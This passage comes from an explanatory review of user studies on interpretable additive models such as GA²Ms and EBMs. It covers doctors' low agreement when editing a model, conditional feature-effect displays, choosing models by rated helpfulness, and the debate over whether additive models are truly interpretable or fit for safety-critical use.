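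The doctors agreed no better than chance on which plots to keep, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected a low score, because the question left room for different standards. Some doctors kept most plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only what matched their own knowledge. Even so, the disagreement is a serious problem for repairing models by expert editing, because two doctors editing this model separately could easily have ended up with different models.

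Making the model short enough to read also lowered its AUC. A GA²M with all 714 available features had an AUC of 0.872, while the version for the doctors, with 34 features and 34 pair terms, had an AUC of 0.850.

### Reading interactions

Pair terms make additive models more accurate but may make them harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes replacing them with several curves per feature, each for a different condition on the other features. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A feature's contribution still depends on other features, but only through a few simple rules that a reader can see.

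In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how a change in the hour would affect the prediction. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with a GA²M's curve and heat maps. Among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the scores were 65% and 31%. Everyone used both kinds of display, but the researchers didn't vary the order or balance the datasets, so practice could explain some of the gap.

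Hegselmann and colleagues had found no large difference between curves and heat maps. The two results are compatible because each of the doctors' questions concerned a single plot, whereas to find the full effect of the hour in a GA²M, a reader has to add its curve to a value from every heat map that involves the hour. Even with the better display, people were wrong almost half the time.

### Choosing a model by how helpful it seems

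Many additive models with different curves can fit the same data about equally well, so someone has to choose which one users see. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, based this choice on users' preferences. They trained 92 EBMs on bike-rental data, all with an $R^2$ of at least 0.83. The models differed in which features they left out, how many pair terms they had, how detailed the curves were, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall.

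The 108 participants had management experience and played managers at a rental company. They all rated several models for helpfulness. An algorithm then used these ratings to choose a final model for 53 of them, while the other 55 got one at random. Everyone wrote down five insights from their final model.

Personalisation made no significant difference to insight scores, which averaged 1.82 out of 6 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one. Both groups considered their models very useful, but most of the insights only described the plots, such as noting that rentals were highest on Fridays and Saturdays. Insights were scored on whether they were specific, relevant to the business and based on several variables. They weren't checked for truth, so the study can't show how much anyone learned about bike rentals.

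The 53 people with personalised models got 44 different ones. This is harmless if they only want predictions, but if they want to know how temperature affects demand, some will see a curve that was forced to only rise or only fall and others will see one that wasn't. A helpfulness rating is no evidence of which curve is right.

### Readable models and their critics

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for inherently interpretable models. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, she argued that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions because they may not faithfully represent how the model behaves. Separable additive models avoid this problem because their curves show the exact functions that the model adds together to make a prediction.

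Zhang and colleagues nevertheless urge caution in calling additive models interpretable or fit for safety-critical use. They accept that the curves describe the model, but worry that people treat an additive structure as a "seal of interpretability" even though other curves would fit the data equally well. They argue that this matters less for automating a decision, where predictable behavior may be enough, than for learning about the data, where relying on a single set of curves is risky.

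These positions conflict less than they seem, because Rudin's argument is about what the model does and the critics' argument is about what its curves show about the world. Theory and simulation, not user studies, have to settle whether the curves are unique. The user studies do support Rudin's preference in one respect, since data scientists read GAM plots more accurately than SHAP plots. That is a good reason to choose a separable model when it is about as accurate as a black box.

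The same studies support the critics' caution about safety. A readable model protects patients only if somebody notices a bad curve and corrects it properly. Data scientists missed three quarters of the planted data defects, and doctors could not agree on which curves to remove. None of the four studies measured whether people made better decisions with an additive model than with a black box, and a hospital would need that comparison before relying on readability as a safeguard.
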